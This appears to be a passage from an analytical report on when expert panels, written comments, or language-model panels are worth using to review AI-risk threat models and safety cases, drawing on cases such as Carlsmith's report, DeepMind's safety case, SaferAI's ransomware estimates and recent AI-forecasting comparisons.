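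A calculation about one decision leaves out some benefits of review. An error that reviewers find in this year's report won't reappear in next year's, and other researchers may reuse the corrected figures. Reviewers may suggest a better precaution, or show that the town should study the gates before the wall. Residents may also be more willing to accept a decision that named outsiders have examined, though it's unclear how much more. These benefits don't depend on crossing a threshold, but comments without probabilities can also provide many of them.

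### When a panel is worth having

**Further review is justified when the risk could plausibly fall on either side of the decision threshold.** This follows from arithmetic and needs no experiment. At a threshold of 3%, six of the twelve early reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave estimates above it and six below, which is about as strong a case for further review as there could be. For a precaution worth taking at 0.01%, ten of the twelve were already on the same side, so the case is weaker.

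Applying the condition is harder, because AI companies seldom say what probability of harm would change their plans. American nuclear regulators have a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Anthropic's "low" and "very low" don't give an organiser a comparable number. The organiser can still ask the decision-maker beforehand what probability would change the decision, and should worry if none would. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used its safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research, so their four person-months may have gone into an argument that no decision depended on.

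**The extra cost is justified when the answers arrive in time.** A handful of cases support this condition. METR's review of the automated-research chapter came out when the model was already on sale, and Anthropic revised its sabotage report too quickly to run new experiments. A review can also go out of date. Barrett and colleagues want developers to state how long a safety case remains valid, because DeepMind's depends on a model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are working to build into their products. A four-month panel on one model may finish after the model's successor is in use.

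**Someone has to respond to the reviewers.** The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Anthropic answered METR's objections and changed its text, while American intelligence agencies left accurate crowd forecasts out of their reports. Those two cases differ in many other ways, and nobody seems to have compared similar reviews with and without a duty to reply. But weak evidence is enough to recommend a promise to answer each objection in writing, because it takes very little effort.

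**The extra cost is justified when the premises are precise.** The evidence for this is strong. Livermore's experts barely changed their central views about earthquakes, but better questions about earthquake rates alone cut the estimated mean hazard fivefold. A panel can't make up for a vague premise, and adding reviewers creates more ways to misread it.

The extra cost can be justified when **data are scarce** and no better method exists. Regulators use this condition, and the replication studies give it moderate support. In those studies, a formula based on the original p-value did at least as well as any group of people, so a panel would not have been worth paying for if accuracy were the only goal. Experts' answers are hardest to check when data are scarce, so scarcity is not a reason to trust them.

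**The extra cost is justified when the reviewers know different things.** This is well founded in theory, because averaging can't cancel out a mistake that all the reviewers share. There is less direct evidence about how to find reviewers with different knowledge, though METR's private access to Anthropic clearly helped.

The first three conditions are all necessary. If the panel's answers could not cross the threshold, would come too late, or would be ignored, the panel cannot help the decision, however good its numbers are. Vague premises or like-minded reviewers only make it less useful.

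### When comments are enough

An author whose argument is still changing mainly needs people to find mistakes. A careful probability for a premise is of little use if the author rewrites the premise next month. One careful reader, like the physicist who criticised *AI 2027*, can also be enough to find some of the most damaging mistakes.

The same is true of facts that someone can look up. It would have made no sense, for example, to take the median of ten opinions on whether all sixteen employees in Anthropic's survey had answered the question.

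Comments are also enough when the precaution is cheap. If clearing driftwood from the gates costs $10,000, it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a $1 billion collapse by at least 1 in 100,000. Engineers who disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 6% can probably agree that it does, so they can have the driftwood cleared without resolving their disagreement.

Some reports aren't ready for a full expert review. Barrett and colleagues found serious grounds for rejecting DeepMind's case very early in their review. Because they had little contact with the company, they spent effort filling gaps themselves, for example by working out how the model could cause harm. They note that with closer contact they could have rejected the case quickly and asked for the missing material before going further. An organiser can check for such problems by having two or three people read the report before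 recruiting anyone else.

### Fewer questions

A cheaper form would ask each reviewer only for an overall probability and the weakest premise, with a reason. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that reviewers decide which parts of a safety case are weakest before they see the developer's own assessment.

The early reviews of Carlsmith's report suggest what the short form would miss. Ten reviewers gave probabilities for at least the first five premises. If each had named the premise they thought least likely as the weakest, five of them (Tarsney, Wallace, the anonymous engineer, Garfinkel and Thorstad) would have named the one where they differed from Carlsmith by the largest factor. The other five would have named a different premise, and four of those five were more worried than Carlsmith. Lifland, for example, gave his lowest probability to timelines, where he and Carlsmith both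 said 65%. His largest disagreement was about disempowerment, to which he gave 80% and Carlsmith gave 40%.

A worried reviewer disagrees by finding a step strong where the author finds it weak, so asking for the weakest premise works well for sceptics but badly for everyone else. A better question is, "Which of the author's probabilities would you change most, and to what?" Reviewers need to see the author's figures to answer this, so they should write down their own overall probability first.

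People disagree about whether the detailed questions are worth asking. In an online exchange about SaferAI's method, a critic argued that security specialists would estimate the damage from AI-assisted crime more accurately if someone described the AI model and asked them for a total. SaferAI's calculation multiplies separate factors as if they were independent, but a very profitable attack would attract more criminals, and heavy losses would make companies improve their defences. Specialists asked for a total could allow for both effects.

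SaferAI replied that its specialists often interpreted even narrow questions differently, so with one broad question each might imagine a different scenario. It cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question down improved estimates, but conceded that it had not compared the two approaches itself. It also said that agreement was easier to reach on narrow questions. The critic thought this was a bad reason to prefer them, because if people agree on every factor but still disagree about the total, they disagree about the model, and the organiser has hidden that by choosing the model for them. That seems right, and it is a good argument for always asking for the total as well, which adds one line to the form.

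If reviewers can spare another hour, a conversation in pairs may be the best use of it. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers scored research proposals alone, discussed their disagreements with a partner and then scored again. At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 68% after the discussions, once Baig and colleagues had dropped answers that the researchers did not feel strongly confident about. Some of the rise must come from leaving out the hard cases, but partners persuading each other can't explain it, because each researcher was compared with people from a different pair. Some disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal, which a short conversation can fix.

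### Panels of language models

Lorenz and Fritz replaced everyone in a Delphi study with a language model. Five copies of a model each play an invented specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. They receive the same briefing and answer separately, with written reasons. Another copy summarises the answers without attributing them to anyone, and the five then answer again.

The true chance that a given attack will succeed is unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on numbers they could check. They took published scores of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, hid one score at a time, and had the panel estimate it from the rest. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' mean score. When Lorenz and Fritz also hid the names of the agents and the tests, the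 estimates were little better than noise, so the models had been using knowledge about the agents.

The models performed well on a fairly easy problem. They were filling in a missing table entry and could see the entries around it, whereas Carlsmith's premises have no neighbouring entries. The models were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true score between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks.

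Lorenz and Fritz also compared the models with human panels. In an earlier SaferAI study, two groups of specialists had estimated how much AI would help someone write malware, and the groups differed from each other by about 17 points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one of the groups by 5 points. On SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the models were again close to the specialists on probabilities but not on numbers of criminals or attacks. Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the specialists of how much AI would increase those numbers, at least when the AI was very capable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given lower estimates than the specialists when SaferAI used it, and the gap in total risk widened as the assumed AI became more capable. An organiser therefore can't apply a standard correction. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's report, so it would be good for an unconnected team to repeat these comparisons.

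One disagreement between the human specialists and the language models came from how the models read the question. The briefing said that 30% of ransomware victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. The specialists were meant to estimate the amount when a victim pays, but most of the specialists simulated by the models started from the average over all successful attacks, 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found this in the models' written reasoning. After they reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. They knew to look because they had human answers to compare with, but an organiser without any could still run draft questions through a model and check its reasoning before recruiting reviewers. If the model misreads a question, some of the reviewers may too, and finding out from the model is much cheaper.

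The models did worse on the distant future. Lorenz and Fritz had them repeat Bamber's study of ice sheets, which was published before their training ended and so may have been in their training data. For 2050 with high warming, both models put the median contribution to sea level at about 65 mm, roughly half the specialists' 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Adding measurements from after 2018 to the briefing lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%. One advantage of models over people is that a whole panel can be rerun whenever new evidence appears, but nobody will know for decades whether the new figures are better.

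Five specialists played by one language model also provide much less independent judgment than five reviewers. On the ransomware questions, specialists played by the same model differed by only 2.4 points on average in the first round and 0.5 after seeing the summary. The same specialist played by different models differed by 4.8 points and then 4.4. Specialists played by the same model presumably make similar errors too, so their agreement is very weak evidence that they are right. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, similarly reports that combining forecasts from different families of models improved accuracy, while giving one model several personalities seemed to add little or nothing. An organiser who wants a panel of language models should use models from several companies and publish their first-round answers, because seeing the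 summary makes later answers more alike.

### The dispute over AI and superforecasters

Language models have become much better forecasters since those tests, and in July 2026 people began to argue in earnest about whether they had caught up with the best humans. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) extrapolated from Metaculus scores and put the best AI systems at about 31 points and top human forecasters at 36. Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results from the institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

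Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the superforecasters had last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024, and that the newer systems had answered none of the same questions. The institute adjusts for how hard the questions are, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Earlier in the year, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had collected other doubts from superforecasters. They said that many of the questions are about topics such as weather, sport and financial prices, where quick access to data helps a great deal, and that so many systems enter that one will eventually come first by luck.

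Another problem is that a high rank on ForecastBench's market questions may not require much judgement, because entrants are given the current market price and could have outscored most of the field by copying it. A reviewer of a threat-model report has no such price to copy. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August scored worse than the price they were given. None beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, and Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

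Metaculus has since run something closer to the contest Hatch wanted, with people and AI systems answering the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be chance. The margin was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The four best individual forecasters in the 2026 results were still human. Metaculus's professionals are not superforecasters, as Hatch would point out, because Good Judgment selects and trains its own people and combines their answers as a team. But those differences seem unlikely to add anything close to the 20 points that AI systems have made up in about a year.

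de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, is a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, and who now thinks they are close. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, so both sides of this argument have something to sell. On questions that resolve within months, the fairest reading is probably that good AI systems and top human forecasters are now about level.

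The AI systems are also cheap. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the top fifteen entrants in one Metaculus tournament spent about $1.40 per question. At that rate, SaferAI's fifty estimates would have cost $70. This makes AI systems an obvious choice for short-range questions that bear on a report, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by next year. But using more of them doesn't always improve the forecast. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 AI systems did 12 points worse than the professionals. And even if an AI system matches superforecasters, the doubts about their forecasts for 2070 also apply to its own.

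### Predicting events and judging arguments

A reviewer also has to judge whether an argument is good, and language models seem to be much worse at that. After their researchers discussed the proposals, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which the scores differed clearly and the researchers felt confident. They estimate that another researcher would pick the same proposal 77% of the time. The best language model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, or on about 55 of the 92 pairs. Guessing would average 46, give or take about five, so the model's result was barely distinguishable from chance. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance.

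The test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals are promising. A model with better judgement than theirs would also score badly. That is hard to rule out, but scores close to 50% look more like guessing than better judgement. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how closely each one stuck to it.

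Baig and colleagues used research proposals in their test because nobody can easily check which of two is better. The premises of a threat model are at least as hard to check. No experiment can show whether a trillion-dollar failure would lead to permanent human disempowerment, so a reviewer can judge that premise only by the argument for it. An organiser who asks a language model for the weakest step in a threat model relies on much the same kind of judgement.
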